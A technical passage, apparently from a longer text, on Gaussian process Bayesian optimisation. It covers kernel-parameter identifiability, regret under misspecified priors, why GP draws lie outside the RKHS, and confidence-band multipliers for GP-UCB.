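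With $\nu=5/2$, a prior with amplitude 1 and lengthscale 0.2 is equivalent to one with amplitude 5.66 and lengthscale 0.4, so even arbitrarily dense sampling of the region cannot distinguish them with certainty.

Therefore, no method can estimate the amplitude or the lengthscale consistently from such data. If an estimator converged to the true lengthscale under every prior, a subsequence of its values would converge to 0.2 with probability one under the first prior. Because the two priors are equivalent, the same subsequence would also converge to 0.2 under the second prior, where the true lengthscale is 0.4. The ratio, however, can be estimated consistently by fixing the lengthscale at any value, right or wrong, and choosing the amplitude by maximum likelihood.

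The effect is visible at moderate sample sizes. Zhang simulated 1,000 surfaces on the unit square with $\nu=1/2$, variance 1 and lengthscale 0.2. Going from 125 to 289 noise-free readings cut the standard deviation of the estimated ratio from 0.78 to 0.46, but that of the estimated lengthscale fell only from 0.066 to 0.058, and that of the estimated variance from 0.28 to 0.27. With measurement noise, the ratio and the noise variance are still the only quantities that can be estimated consistently, according to *On identifiability and consistency of the nugget in Gaussian spatial process models* (2019). Averaging over the kernel's parameters does not solve the problem. *Bayesian Fixed-domain Asymptotics for Covariance Parameters in a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) notes that a posterior distribution over amplitude and lengthscale cannot be expected to concentrate on the true pair.

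Whether a change of amplitude can compensate for a wrong lengthscale depends on the dimension. Two Matérn priors with the same smoothness $\nu$ and the same ratio $\sigma^2/\ell^{2\nu}$ but different lengthscales differ mainly in their slow, long-range variation. At frequency $\xi$ the relative difference between their variances shrinks like $|\xi|^{-2}$, so its square shrinks like $|\xi|^{-4}$. Higher dimensions contain more frequencies of each size, and the sum of the squares is finite only in dimension three or lower. Anderes proved that the two priors are mutually singular above dimension four. Pillai (2026), in *Microergodicity implies orthogonality of Matérn fields on bounded domains in R^4*, proved the same result in dimension four, where the sum diverges only logarithmically. In four or more dimensions, which covers many optimisation problems, any error in the lengthscale therefore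 makes the assumed prior singular with respect to the true one, whatever the amplitude.

### Why a wrong prior can still predict well

Singularity between the assumed and true priors is a poor guide to the quality of predictions. Stein (1988), in *Asymptotically Efficient Prediction of a Random Field with a Misspecified Covariance Function*, showed that if the two priors are equivalent, the ratio of the assumed prior's mean squared error to the best achievable error tends to one as readings accumulate around the point to be predicted. Stein (1990), in *Uniform Asymptotic Optimality of Linear Predictions of a Random Field*, extended this to all predictions at once as readings become dense in a bounded region. Predictions at a point with close neighbours depend mostly on the kernel's behaviour at short distances, which equivalent priors share.

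Stein's conclusion holds under a weaker condition than equivalence. Kirchner and Bolin (2020), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for asymptotically optimal linear prediction of random fields*, use the example of a rescaled kernel, which gives a singular prior but exactly the same predictions. They show that, for kernels with the same eigenfunctions and equal prior means, the necessary and sufficient condition is that $\tilde\lambda_j/\lambda_j$ converges to some positive constant $a$. Predictions are then asymptotically as good as under the true prior, and the ratio of the model's reported variance to the true variance tends to $a$. The width of the band is therefore off by a factor of $\sqrt a$ in the limit. The Feldman–Hájek criterion is stricter because it requires $a=1$ and fast convergence.

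For the exponential kernel ($\nu=1/2$) in one dimension, the posterior standard deviation halfway between two noise-free readings a distance $h$ apart is $\sigma_f\sqrt{\tanh(h/2\ell)}$, and readings further out do not change it. The table compares the three priors that Zhang used. The first is the true prior, the second is equivalent to it, and the third has a ratio 10 per cent too low.

| Gap $h$ between readings | Variance 1, lengthscale 0.2 | Variance 2, lengthscale 0.4 | Variance 1.8, lengthscale 0.4 |
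|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.212 |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.664 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 1.303 | 1.236 |

At the smallest gap, the first two priors agree to three digits, while the third gives a band 5 per cent too narrow, as $\sqrt{0.9}=0.949$ predicts. More data will not remove that error. Zhang found the same pattern with 289 readings on the unit square. All three priors gave similar predictions, but the third gave different variances, even though its covariance curve is closer to the truth than the second's. *Beyond Matérn* (2019) proves a similar result for a wider family of kernels. If the smoothness is right, any values of the other parameters give efficient predictions, and if the ratio also matches, the reported error is right too.

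For an optimiser, the bottom row matters at least as much as the top one. Stein's theorems need dense readings near the point in question, but Iwazaki showed that GP-UCB ends up sampling mostly near the maximum. Elsewhere the gaps stay wide, and there the equivalent prior gives a standard deviation 31 per cent larger than the true one. This overestimate leads to extra exploration. If instead the objective is drawn from the equivalent prior and the algorithm assumes the original one, its band is too narrow in the regions it has yet to explore.

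### The price for Thompson sampling

Asymptotic results say little about short runs, for which Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give a bound. Let an algorithm run for $H$ rounds, let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{TV}}$ be the total variation distance between the true and the assumed prior, and suppose that the values of any one function differ by at most $M$. The expected total reward of Thompson sampling with the wrong prior then differs from its reward with the right prior by at most

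$$2H^2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{TV}}\,M.$$

One factor of $H$ comes from small differences in behaviour that accumulate. In each round the two versions of the algorithm choose inputs from posteriors whose expected distance is at most $2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{TV}}$, so over the run the distributions of their histories differ by at most $2H\varepsilon_{\mathrm{TV}}$. The other factor comes from the loss due to a different history, which can be as high as $HM$. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is close to $H^2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{TV}}/2$ with $M=1$, so the quadratic dependence on $H$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

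With $M=1$ and a distance of 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 2 out of a possible 10 over ten rounds. At 50 rounds it allows a loss of 50, the maximum possible, so it is uninformative. If the range $M$ holds under both priors, the simple transfer gives a much smaller bound, because the expected regret under $Q$ exceeds the expected regret under $P$ by at most $HM\varepsilon_{\mathrm{TV}}$, or 0.5 over 50 rounds. But the two bounds have different baselines. The transfer compares the algorithm with its own expected performance under $P$, while Simchowitz and colleagues compare it with an algorithm that knows the truth, which may do far better than that.

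Their theorem has a version for Gaussian priors on finitely many inputs, with an extra factor that grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of inputs. It covers algorithms whose choices change little when the posterior changes little. GP-UCB is not one of them, because an arbitrarily small change in the posterior can change which input has the highest upper confidence bound. The theorem's guarantee also depends on total variation, so it has the problem shown in the first table, and a 10 per cent error in amplitude on 1,000 inputs makes it vacuous.

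### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

If the same kind of problem comes up repeatedly, the earlier functions are a sample from the true prior. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a number of earlier tasks of order $|D|^4/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{TV}}^2$, with two readings per task, is enough to learn a Gaussian prior on $|D|$ inputs to within distance $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{TV}}$. That is far too many tasks for a large grid. In their simulation with six inputs and ten rounds per task, an algorithm that learned both the prior mean and the covariances came close to the algorithm with the correct prior after 5,000 exploratory tasks. A version that learned only the mean levelled off at a much lower reward.

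Wang, Kim and Kaelbling (2018), in *Regret bounds for meta Bayesian optimization with an unknown Gaussian process prior*, avoid total variation altogether. They estimate the mean and the covariance matrix directly from $N$ earlier functions, with no assumption about the form of the kernel, and run GP-UCB with a multiplier that allows for the estimation error. Their theorem for a finite set of inputs assumes that:

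- the new function and all the earlier ones are independent draws from the same Gaussian process;
- the earlier data include a noisy reading of every function at every input, or enough of them to fill in the rest;
- $N\ge 4\log(6/\delta)+T+2$, which comes to 119 earlier functions for 100 rounds and $\delta=0.1$.

The third condition keeps the estimated variances away from zero, since each reading of the new function removes one degree of freedom from the estimated covariance. With $\delta=0.1$ and $N=200$, the multiplier in round 100 is 4.7, and it falls toward 2.6 as $N$ grows.

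The theorem bounds the gap between the objective's maximum and its value at the best point sampled. As $N$ and $T$ grow, the bound decreases to a constant proportional to the noise level, whereas with a known prior the gap tends to zero. The constant remains because the sample covariance estimates $k$ plus the noise variance and the method does not separate them, so its uncertainty band never becomes narrower than the noise. For a continuous domain, the theorem also requires a known, finite set of basis functions that generate the kernel.

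Wang, Kim and Kaelbling tested the method on robot planning, where the objective scores a candidate way of picking up an object among obstacles. With 1,800 earlier problems and 162 candidate grasps, the method clearly beat standard Bayesian optimisation with a squared-exponential kernel, except when it had only 1 per cent of the earlier data. In a harder task that added the robot's position and the placement of the object, the standard method did worse than random choice. These scores are hardly draws from a Gaussian process, so the experiments support the method more than the theorem, but they do show how much a badly chosen kernel can hurt performance.

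More recent work needs less data but assumes more knowledge of the prior. *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Unknown Prior* (2024) and *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling* (2025) both assume that the true prior is on a known list of candidates. Their algorithms, one built on GP-UCB and the other on Thompson sampling, discard candidates whose predictions disagree too much with the readings. The user must still know enough to put the true prior on the list, though not which candidate it is. Zhang's theorem also limits elimination. In up to three dimensions, no number of readings is guaranteed to distinguish two Matérn priors with the same smoothness and the same ratio $\sigma_f^2/\ell^{2\nu}$, even though their uncertainty bands may differ widely where the algorithm has not yet sampled.

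## Why draws from a Gaussian process lie outside its reproducing kernel Hilbert space

Instead of assuming that $f$ is a draw from a prior, one can treat $f$ as fixed and assume that its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is at most a known number $B$. For the usual kernels on a continuous domain, the bounded-norm theorem does not cover draws from the prior with the same kernel, however large $B$ is, because a draw has infinite RKHS norm with probability one.

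### The space and its norm

Every kernel $k$ has exactly one RKHS. To construct it, start with all finite weighted sums of kernel curves, with weights of either sign, and give them the norm

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \|f\|_k^2=\mathbf c^\top K_n\,\mathbf c.$$

Here $\mathbf c$ lists the weights, and $K_n$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The space also contains the limits of all sequences of such sums whose members become arbitrarily close to one another in this norm. It is named for the reproducing property, which is that the inner product of $f$ with the curve $k(\cdot,x)$ equals $f(x)$. This implies that $|f(x)|\le\|f\|_k\sqrt{k(x,x)}$. With amplitude 1, a function of norm 1 stays between −1 and 1, while a draw from the prior lies outside that interval at any given input with probability 32 per cent.

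A function's norm grows with its size and roughness. Among all functions with given values $\mathbf f$ at $n$ inputs, the smallest squared norm is $\mathbf f^\top K_n^{-1}\mathbf f$, where $K_n$ is the kernel matrix of those inputs. Under the squared-exponential kernel with amplitude 1 and lengthscale 3, any function with $f(0)=f(1)=1$ has norm at least 1.01, and any function with $f(0)=1$ and $f(1)=0$ has norm at least 3.08. If the lengthscale is 1, the minimum for $f(0)=1$ and $f(1)=0$ falls to 1.26. A bound $B$ on the norm therefore has no meaning until the user fixes the kernel and its parameters.

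For a stationary kernel on the whole of $\mathbb R^d$, the norm has a form that shows what counts as rough. Let $\hat f(\xi)$ be the Fourier transform of $f$ at frequency $\xi$ and $\hat k(\xi)$ that of the kernel. Then

$$\|f\|_k^2=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}}\int_{\mathbb R^d}\frac{|\hat f(\xi)|^2}{\hat k(\xi)}\,d\xi.$$

High frequencies add heavily to the RKHS norm because $\hat k$ is small there. For a Matérn kernel, $\hat k$ falls like $|\xi|^{-(2\nu+d)}$, and the RKHS is the Sobolev space of order $\nu+d/2$. When that order is a whole number, the space consists of functions whose derivatives up to that order are square-integrable. For the squared-exponential kernel, $\hat k$ falls like $e^{-\ell^2|\xi|^2/2}$, so its RKHS contains far fewer functions.

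### The squared norm of a draw is a sum of infinitely many squares

A second description of the RKHS makes the comparison with draws easy. On a closed and bounded domain, a continuous kernel has eigenfunctions $\phi_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i>0$, which satisfy $\int k(x,x')\phi_i(x')\,dx'=\lambda_i\phi_i(x)$. The RKHS consists of the functions

$$f=\sum_i \alpha_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\phi_i\quad\text{with}\quad \|f\|_k^2=\sum_i\alpha_i^2<\infty.$$

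A draw from the prior has an expansion in the same functions, known as the Karhunen–Loève expansion:

$$f=\sum_i z_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\phi_i,\qquad z_1,z_2,\dots\ \text{independent and standard normal}.$$

The coefficients of an RKHS function must shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum, but the coefficients $z_i$ of a draw never shrink, since each $z_i^2$ has mean 1. The squared norm of the draw's first $n$ terms has mean $n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2n}$, so the norm is close to $\sqrt n$, which is about 10 for 100 terms and 100 for 10,000 terms.

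Kanagawa and colleagues warn that this calculation alone is not a proof, because the partial sums converge to the draw in mean square at each input, which does not imply convergence in the RKHS norm. The missing step is that integrating the draw against $\phi_i$ and dividing by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ gives $z_i$. If the draw were in the RKHS, its coefficients $\alpha_i$ would have to be the $z_i$, and $\sum_i z_i^2$ would be finite. But by the law of large numbers, that sum is infinite with probability one.

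The argument depends only on the number of eigenfunctions, not on how smooth the draws are. Squared-exponential draws have derivatives of every order and still lie outside the RKHS. Non-zero constant functions on an interval also lie outside it. The functions $t^n e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}/(\ell^n\sqrt{n!})$ for $n=0,1,2,\dots$ form an orthonormal basis of the squared-exponential RKHS. Expanding the constant function 1 in this basis gives squared coefficients at even $n$ starting 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125. They decrease like $1/\sqrt{\pi m}$ at $n=2m$, so slowly that their sum is infinite. A constant is still much closer to the space than a draw is, since the squared coefficients over the first 100 basis functions sum to about 8 for the constant 1 and about 100 for a typical draw.

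### Brownian motion

For Brownian motion on the unit interval, we can see the norm diverge without any eigenfunctions. The kernel is $k(x,x')=\min(x,x')$. Its RKHS contains the functions that start at zero and have a finite value of

$$\|f\|_k^2=\int_0^1 f'(x)^2\,dx.$$

Joining the values of a Brownian path at $N$ equally spaced points with straight lines gives the function of smallest norm through those points. Each change $\Delta$ between neighbouring points has variance $1/N$. The slope on that piece is $N\Delta$, so the piece contributes $(N\Delta)^2\cdot\frac1N=N\Delta^2$ to the integral, which is 1 on average. The squared norm is therefore about $N$. The table shows the norm (not squared) for two ordinary functions and a Brownian path, each interpolated this way.

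| Grid points $N$ | $f(x)=x$ | $f(x)=\sin 2\pi x$ | Brownian path (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4.37 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.44 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.44 | 100 |

With 10 grid points, the sine curve has a larger norm than the Brownian path. Refining the grid barely changes the sine curve's norm, because the slopes of its pieces approach the curve's derivative. The slopes of the Brownian path keep growing, as they did for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process in the discussion of continuous domains.

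### Which larger spaces contain the draws

Parzen stated the exclusion of draws without proof, and Kallianpur and Le Page later proved it, according to the history in Karvonen and Sørensen (2026), *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces*. Driscoll then asked in 1973 whether the RKHS of some other kernel $\tilde k$ might contain the draws of a process with kernel $k$. Driscoll's theorem, which Lukić and Beder freed from its continuity assumptions in 2001, shows that the probability is always 0 or 1. It is 1 exactly when the RKHS of $\tilde k$ contains that of $k$ and

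$$\sum_i\bigl\|\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\phi_i\bigr\|_{\tilde k}^2<\infty.$$

At $n$ inputs, the smallest squared $\tilde k$-norm of a function through the drawn values is $\mathbf f^\top\tilde K_n^{-1}\mathbf f$, and its average over draws is the trace of $\tilde K_n^{-1}K_n$. The sum above is finite when these traces stay bounded as the inputs fill the domain. With $\tilde k=k$ the trace is $n$, which grows without bound, so the norm is again infinite.

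If the two kernels share their eigenfunctions and $\tilde k$ has eigenvalues $\tilde\lambda_i$, the condition becomes $\sum_i\lambda_i/\tilde\lambda_i<\infty$, so the eigenvalues of $\tilde k$ must decay more slowly than those of $k$. Raising the amplitude multiplies every $\tilde\lambda_i$ by the same constant, which cannot make a divergent sum converge. Shortening the lengthscale of a Matérn kernel doesn't help either, because Matérn kernels with the same $\nu$ have the same functions in their RKHS whatever the lengthscale.

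Powers of the RKHS do this systematically. Replace each $\lambda_i$ with $\lambda_i^\theta$ for some $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Small eigenvalues become larger, so the space grows as $\theta$ falls. Steinwart (2026), in *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space?*, shows that, when the powered kernel has finite values, the draws lie in its RKHS exactly if

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^{1-\theta}<\infty.$$

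The eigenvalues of the squared-exponential kernel decay faster than any power of $i$, so the sum is finite for every $\theta<1$ and the draws lie just outside the original space. For a Matérn kernel, $\lambda_i$ decays like $i^{-(2\nu+d)/d}$, so the sum is finite when $\theta<2\nu/(2\nu+d)$. The power $\theta$ of the Matérn RKHS is a Sobolev space of order $\theta(\nu+d/2)$, which approaches $\nu$ as $\theta$ approaches this limit.

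Draws from a Matérn prior therefore have smoothness just below $\nu$, while functions in the RKHS have smoothness at least $\nu+d/2$. The gap of $d/2$ grows with the dimension $d$. The table shows this gap for the common default $\nu=5/2$ and lists any Matérn kernels whose RKHS contains the draws.

| Dimension $d$ | Smoothness of draws | Smoothness of RKHS functions | Smoothness parameter of a Matérn kernel whose RKHS contains the draws |
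|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just below 2.5 | 3 | below 2 |
| 2 | just below 2.5 | 3.5 | below 1.5 |
| 4 | just below 2.5 | 4.5 | below 0.5 |
| 6 | just below 2.5 | 5.5 | none |

The limits in the last column are sharp. In two dimensions, the probability that a draw lies in the RKHS of the Matérn kernel with parameter exactly 1.5 is zero.

### When no such space exists

Steinwart proves that some RKHS contains the draws from a Matérn prior if and only if $\nu>d/2$. With $\nu=5/2$, no RKHS of any kernel contains them in five or more dimensions. The last row of the table is therefore a counterexample to the common summary that draws lie in a slightly larger RKHS.

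The obstacle is easy to see for powers of an RKHS. Suppose that the eigenfunctions are bounded and not too small on average, as sines and cosines are. The powered kernel then has finite values only if $\sum_i\lambda_i^\theta$ is finite, and the draws lie in its space only if $\sum_i\lambda_i^{1-\theta}$ is finite. One of the exponents $\theta$ and $1-\theta$ is at most one half, so both sums can be finite only if

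$$\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}<\infty.$$

Steinwart shows that this condition is necessary for every RKHS of bounded functions, whereas Driscoll's theorem can only test one candidate RKHS at a time.

Brownian motion narrowly fails the condition. Its eigenvalues are $1/((i-\tfrac12)^2\pi^2)$, so their square roots decrease like $1/(\pi i)$. The sum of these square roots is infinite, although the first million add up to only about 5. Steinwart concludes that no RKHS contains the paths of Brownian motion, and the same holds for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

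Steinwart's condition depends on dimension for the usual Matérn kernel, which treats all directions alike. If the kernel on a cube is instead a product of one-dimensional Matérn kernels, one for each coordinate, the condition is $\nu>1/2$ in every dimension. With $\nu=5/2$ in each factor, draws therefore lie in some RKHS even when $d=20$.

Karvonen and Sørensen extend Driscoll's theorem to reproducing kernel Banach spaces, whose norm need not come from an inner product. Point evaluation must still be continuous, meaning that two functions close in norm are close at every input. For a separable such space, the draws lie inside if the random series $\sum_i z_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\phi_i$ converges in its norm with probability one, and otherwise they lie outside. For Brownian motion, the series converges in some Banach spaces, such as those of functions with fractional smoothness $a<1/2$, measured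 by integrating $p$-th powers instead of squares, where $p>2$ and $a>1/p$. However, the regret theorems for functions of bounded norm are about Hilbert spaces.

### There is no smallest space of draws

To describe more closely where the draws lie, *Small Sample Spaces for Gaussian Processes* (Karvonen, 2021) uses more flexible enlargements of the RKHS than its powers. Given any orthonormal basis $h_n$ of the RKHS and positive weights $w_n$, the functions $f=\sum_n f_n h_n$ with $\sum_n f_n^2/w_n<\infty$ form another RKHS under mild conditions. This larger space contains the draws with probability one if $\sum_n 1/w_n$ is finite and with probability zero if it is infinite.

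The weights $w_n=n$ just fail, and $w_n=n^{1.01}$ succeed. The weights $n\log(n+1)$ and $n\log^2(n+1)$ are closer together, and again the first fails and the second succeeds. With probability one, the draws therefore lie in the space for $n\log^2(n+1)$ but outside the space for $n\log(n+1)$. This gap can always be narrowed further because no series marks the boundary between convergence and divergence, so there is no smallest RKHS of this form that contains the draws.

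Karvonen also characterises the functions that belong to every set of probability one built from these spaces by countably many set operations. They are the functions whose squared coefficients stay below some constant and, after finitely many terms, above some positive constant. A draw has probability zero of being such a function, because among infinitely many independent normal coefficients, some squares exceed any given constant and others come arbitrarily close to zero. The description is still a useful picture of a typical draw, because the coefficients neither shrink nor grow systematically.

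### Neither regret theorem contains the other

On a continuous domain, the prior gives probability zero to the whole RKHS, so Theorem 1, which averages over draws, guarantees nothing for the functions in it. Conversely, almost all draws fall outside any theorem for functions with norm at most $B$, however large $B$ is. When Driscoll's theorem provides a larger RKHS that contains almost all draws, the algorithm could use that space's rougher kernel $\tilde k$, but the information gain would be larger. The algorithm would also still lack a fixed $B$, since the $\tilde k$-norm of a draw is finite but random.

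On a finite set of $n$ inputs with an invertible kernel matrix, every function has finite norm, so draws lie inside the space. The squared norm of a draw is a sum of $n$ squared standard normals. On the earlier grid of 1,000 inputs, a draw has norm about 32. The bound $B=34$ holds for more than 99.9 per cent of draws, while $B=10$ holds with probability below $10^{-304}$. The bounded-norm theorem could therefore cover typical draws, but its multiplier grows with $B$, whereas the multiplier for draws on this grid was 6.86 after 1,000 rounds.

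Karvonen notes that, for the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, functions in the RKHS can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain as closely as one likes. This includes draws from the process, even though they lie outside the RKHS with probability one. As the approximation to a draw improves, the norms of the approximating functions grow without limit. The rate of that growth determines the added regret, which a later section covers.

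### The posterior mean always lies in the RKHS

The posterior mean lies in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space whatever the true function is, because it is a finite sum of kernel curves centred on the observed inputs, with weights $(K_t+\sigma_\eta^2I)^{-1}\mathbf y_t$. It is also the kernel ridge regression estimate, the function $g$ that minimises $\sum_i(y_i-g(x_i))^2+\sigma_\eta^2\|g\|_k^2$. Its norm is finite even when the true function is a draw with infinite norm.

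Kanagawa and colleagues explain that, despite this mismatch, the posterior mean converges to the true function at the best possible rate when that function is as smooth as the draws, and therefore rougher than anything in the RKHS. They conclude that the two modelling assumptions do not contradict each other.

The norm of the posterior mean is a poor estimate of the norm of $f$. If the prior is right and the inputs are fixed in advance, the expected squared norm of the posterior mean is the trace of $K_t(K_t+\sigma_\eta^2I)^{-1}$. Each eigenvalue $\kappa$ of $K_t$ contributes $\kappa/(\kappa+\sigma_\eta^2)$ to the trace, which is at most $\log(1+\kappa/\sigma_\eta^2)$, so the trace is at most twice the information gain of the readings. With the squared-exponential kernel, the information gain grows only like a power of $\log t$. A user who chooses $B$ by tracking the norm of the posterior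 mean could therefore see it almost level off even though the norm of $f$ is infinite.

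## Regret bounds for a fixed function of bounded norm

Theorem 3 of Srinivas and colleagues is about a fixed function $f$ in the RKHS. Their paper bounds the squared norm. With $B$ as a bound on the norm itself, the multiplier is

$$\beta_t=\sqrt{2B^2+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)}.$$

GP-UCB with this multiplier satisfies $R_T\le\beta_T\sqrt{C_1T\gamma_T}$ for every $T\ge1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and the same $C_1$ as in Theorem 1. Only the proof that the band contains $f$ is new. The premises differ from those of Theorem 1 in four ways:

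- The function $f$ is fixed, its norm is at most $B$, and the user knows $B$. (Srinivas and colleagues suggest guessing and doubling $B$ when no bound is available, which a later section takes up.)
- The probability $1-\delta$ refers to the noise alone. The guarantee holds for each function of norm at most $B$, however rare functions like it are under the prior.
- The noise has mean zero given the past and never exceeds $\sigma_\eta$ in size. Its distribution may change with the input or with earlier readings.
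- The algorithm still computes a GP posterior with Gaussian noise, although the theorem assumes neither a random $f$ nor Gaussian noise.

The band of Theorem 1 almost always misses the earlier example with $f(0)=2$ and $f(1)=0$. Theorem 3 also covers this example if $B$ is at least 6.17, the smallest norm a function with these two values can have under the squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 3.

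Gaussian noise violates this condition on the noise because it is unbounded, so the condition is not strictly weaker than the earlier one. Later theorems assume only that the noise is sub-Gaussian with constant $R$, meaning that, given the past, $\mathbb E[e^{s\eta}]\le e^{s^2R^2/2}$ for every $s$. This holds for mean-zero noise that is Gaussian with standard deviation $R$ or never exceeds $R$ in absolute value.

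### The band without noise

Suppose first that the readings are exact. The posterior mean is then $\mu_t(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)f(x_i)$, where the weights are $w(x)=K_t^{-1}\mathbf k_t(x)$. By the reproducing property, every function value is an inner product with $f$, so the error is one too:

$$f(x)-\mu_t(x)=\Bigl\langle f,\;k(\cdot,x)-\sum_i w_i(x)\,k(\cdot,x_i)\Bigr\rangle_k.$$

Multiplying out the squared norm of the second argument gives exactly $\sigma_t^2(x)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then yields

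$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le B\,\sigma_t(x).$$

The bound involves no probability and holds for all inputs at once. With lengthscale 3 again, the smallest-norm function with $f(0)=1$ and $f(1)=0$ has norm 3.08. An exact observation at 0 gives $\mu_1(1)=0.946$ and $\sigma_1(1)=0.324$. The bound allows an error of 1.00 at input 1, and the actual error is 0.946, so the bound is nearly tight. A multiplier of 1.96 in place of 3.08 would allow an error of only 0.64.

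The data can tighten this band. Since $\mu_t$ is orthogonal to $f-\mu_t$ in the RKHS, the squared norm of the difference is at most $B^2-\|\mu_t\|_k^2$, and

$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\sigma_t(x)\sqrt{B^2-\|\mu_t\|_k^2}.$$

In the example this gives 0.946, which is exactly the error. Large readings narrow the band, whereas in a Student-t process they widen it, because $B$ limits the norm of the whole function and the part that the data already account for is no longer available elsewhere. If $\|\mu_t\|_k$ exceeds $B$, no function that satisfies the assumption passes through the data.

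### The band with noise

Now let the algorithm assume noise of variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ while the true noise is sub-Gaussian with constant $R$. The weights become $w(x)=(K_t+\sigma_\eta^2I)^{-1}\mathbf k_t(x)$, and the error splits into two parts:

$$f(x)-\mu_t(x)=\Bigl(f(x)-\sum_i w_i(x)f(x_i)\Bigr)-\sum_i w_i(x)\,\eta_i.$$

The posterior variance splits in the same way:

$$\sigma_t^2(x)=\Bigl\|k(\cdot,x)-\sum_iw_i(x)k(\cdot,x_i)\Bigr\|_k^2+\sigma_\eta^2\sum_iw_i(x)^2.$$

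The first part of the error is therefore still at most $B\sigma_t(x)$. The second part is a weighted sum of noise, and the norm of its weights, $\sqrt{\sum_iw_i(x)^2}$, is at most $\sigma_t(x)/\sigma_\eta$.

If the user fixes all the inputs in advance, the weights are constants and the Gaussian tail bound applies to the sum. For any one input $x$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)|\le\Bigl(B+\frac{R}{\sigma_\eta}\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}\Bigr)\sigma_t(x).$$

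Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, note that this extends to all inputs of a continuous domain with an additional term of order $d\log t$ under the root.

The argument fails when an optimiser chooses its inputs as it goes. The weight on an early noise term depends on where the algorithm sampled afterwards, and those choices depended on the early reading. Suppose an algorithm returns to an input only if its first reading there was high. It then corrects readings that were too high by chance but not those that were too low, so its estimates are too low on average. This isn't a problem if the target is a draw from the prior, because the posterior already conditions on the readings that guided the search. For a fixed function, the proof has to allow for weights that depend on the noise.

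The standard proof does so by separating the noise from the input $x$. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz gives, for all $x$ at once,

$$\Bigl|\sum_iw_i(x)\eta_i\Bigr|\le\frac{\sigma_t(x)}{\sigma_\eta}\sqrt{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\boldsymbol\eta^\top K_t(K_t+\sigma_\eta^2I)^{-1}\boldsymbol\eta.$$

The quantity $Z_t$ measures how well the noise can be mistaken for some function in the RKHS, whichever function fits it best. To bound it, fix a function $g$ and consider

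$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_{i\le t} g(x_i)\eta_i/R-\tfrac12\sum_{i\le t} g(x_i)^2\Bigr).$$

Each input depends only on the past and the next noise term is sub-Gaussian given the past, so the expected value of this expression never rises from one round to the next. The same is true after averaging over functions $g$ drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel $k/\sigma_\eta^2$. The average has a closed form,

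$$\frac{\exp\bigl(Z_t/(2R^2)\bigr)}{\sqrt{\det(I+\sigma_\eta^{-2}K_t)}},$$

which equals 1 before the first reading. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative process of this kind ever exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Write $I_t$ for the information gain of the inputs actually chosen, which is half the logarithm of the determinant. Taking logarithms shows that $Z_t\le R^2(2I_t+2\log(1/\delta))$ in every round, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The multiplier is then

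$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sigma_\eta}\sqrt{2I_t+2\log(1/\delta)}.$$

The proof needs no union bound over inputs or rounds. It uses the Gaussian process only to average over $g$, so the information gain appears in the multiplier even though $f$ is not random.

### From 994 to 6

Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis had already extended this self-normalised argument from linear models to Hilbert spaces, and Chowdhury and Gopalan applied it to GP-UCB in 2017. In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) kept the determinant computed from the actual inputs instead of replacing it with the worst case $\gamma_t$. The table gives the multipliers for $\gamma_t=10$, $t=100$, $\delta=0.1$, $B=1$ and $R=\sigma_\eta=1$.

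| Result | Multiplier | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 3 | $\sqrt{2B^2+300\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)}$ | 994 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | $B+R\sqrt{2(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\log(1/\delta))}$ | 6.2 |
| Self-normalised bound with $\gamma_t$ | $B+\frac{R}{\sigma_\eta}\sqrt{2\gamma_t+2\log(1/\delta)}$ | 6.0 |
| Self-normalised bound with the actual inputs | $B+\frac{R}{\sigma_\eta}\sqrt{2I_t+2\log(1/\delta)}$ | at most 6.0 |
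| Inputs fixed in advance, one $x$ | $B+\frac{R}{\sigma_\eta}\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}$ | 3.4 |

With amplitude 1, the assumption $\|f\|_k\le1$ implies that $|f(x)|\le1$ for every $x$. A band with multiplier 994 is no narrower than this range at an input until $\sigma_t(x)$ falls below 1/994, which takes almost a million readings at that input. With multiplier 6, it takes 35 readings. After 100 rounds, the regret of a function between −1 and 1 cannot exceed 200, but the regret bound is about 107,000 with multiplier 994 and 640 with multiplier 6.

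The computable form can be much smaller than the worst case because it uses the determinant calculated from the actual data. If all 100 readings fall on one input, $I_t$ is 2.31 nats and the multiplier is 4.0. This helps engineers who use the band after learning, for example to design a controller that must be safe for every function in the band. According to Fiedler and colleagues, control engineers had commonly chosen a constant multiplier by hand because the proven ones were too large, but choosing it by hand voids the safety guarantee.

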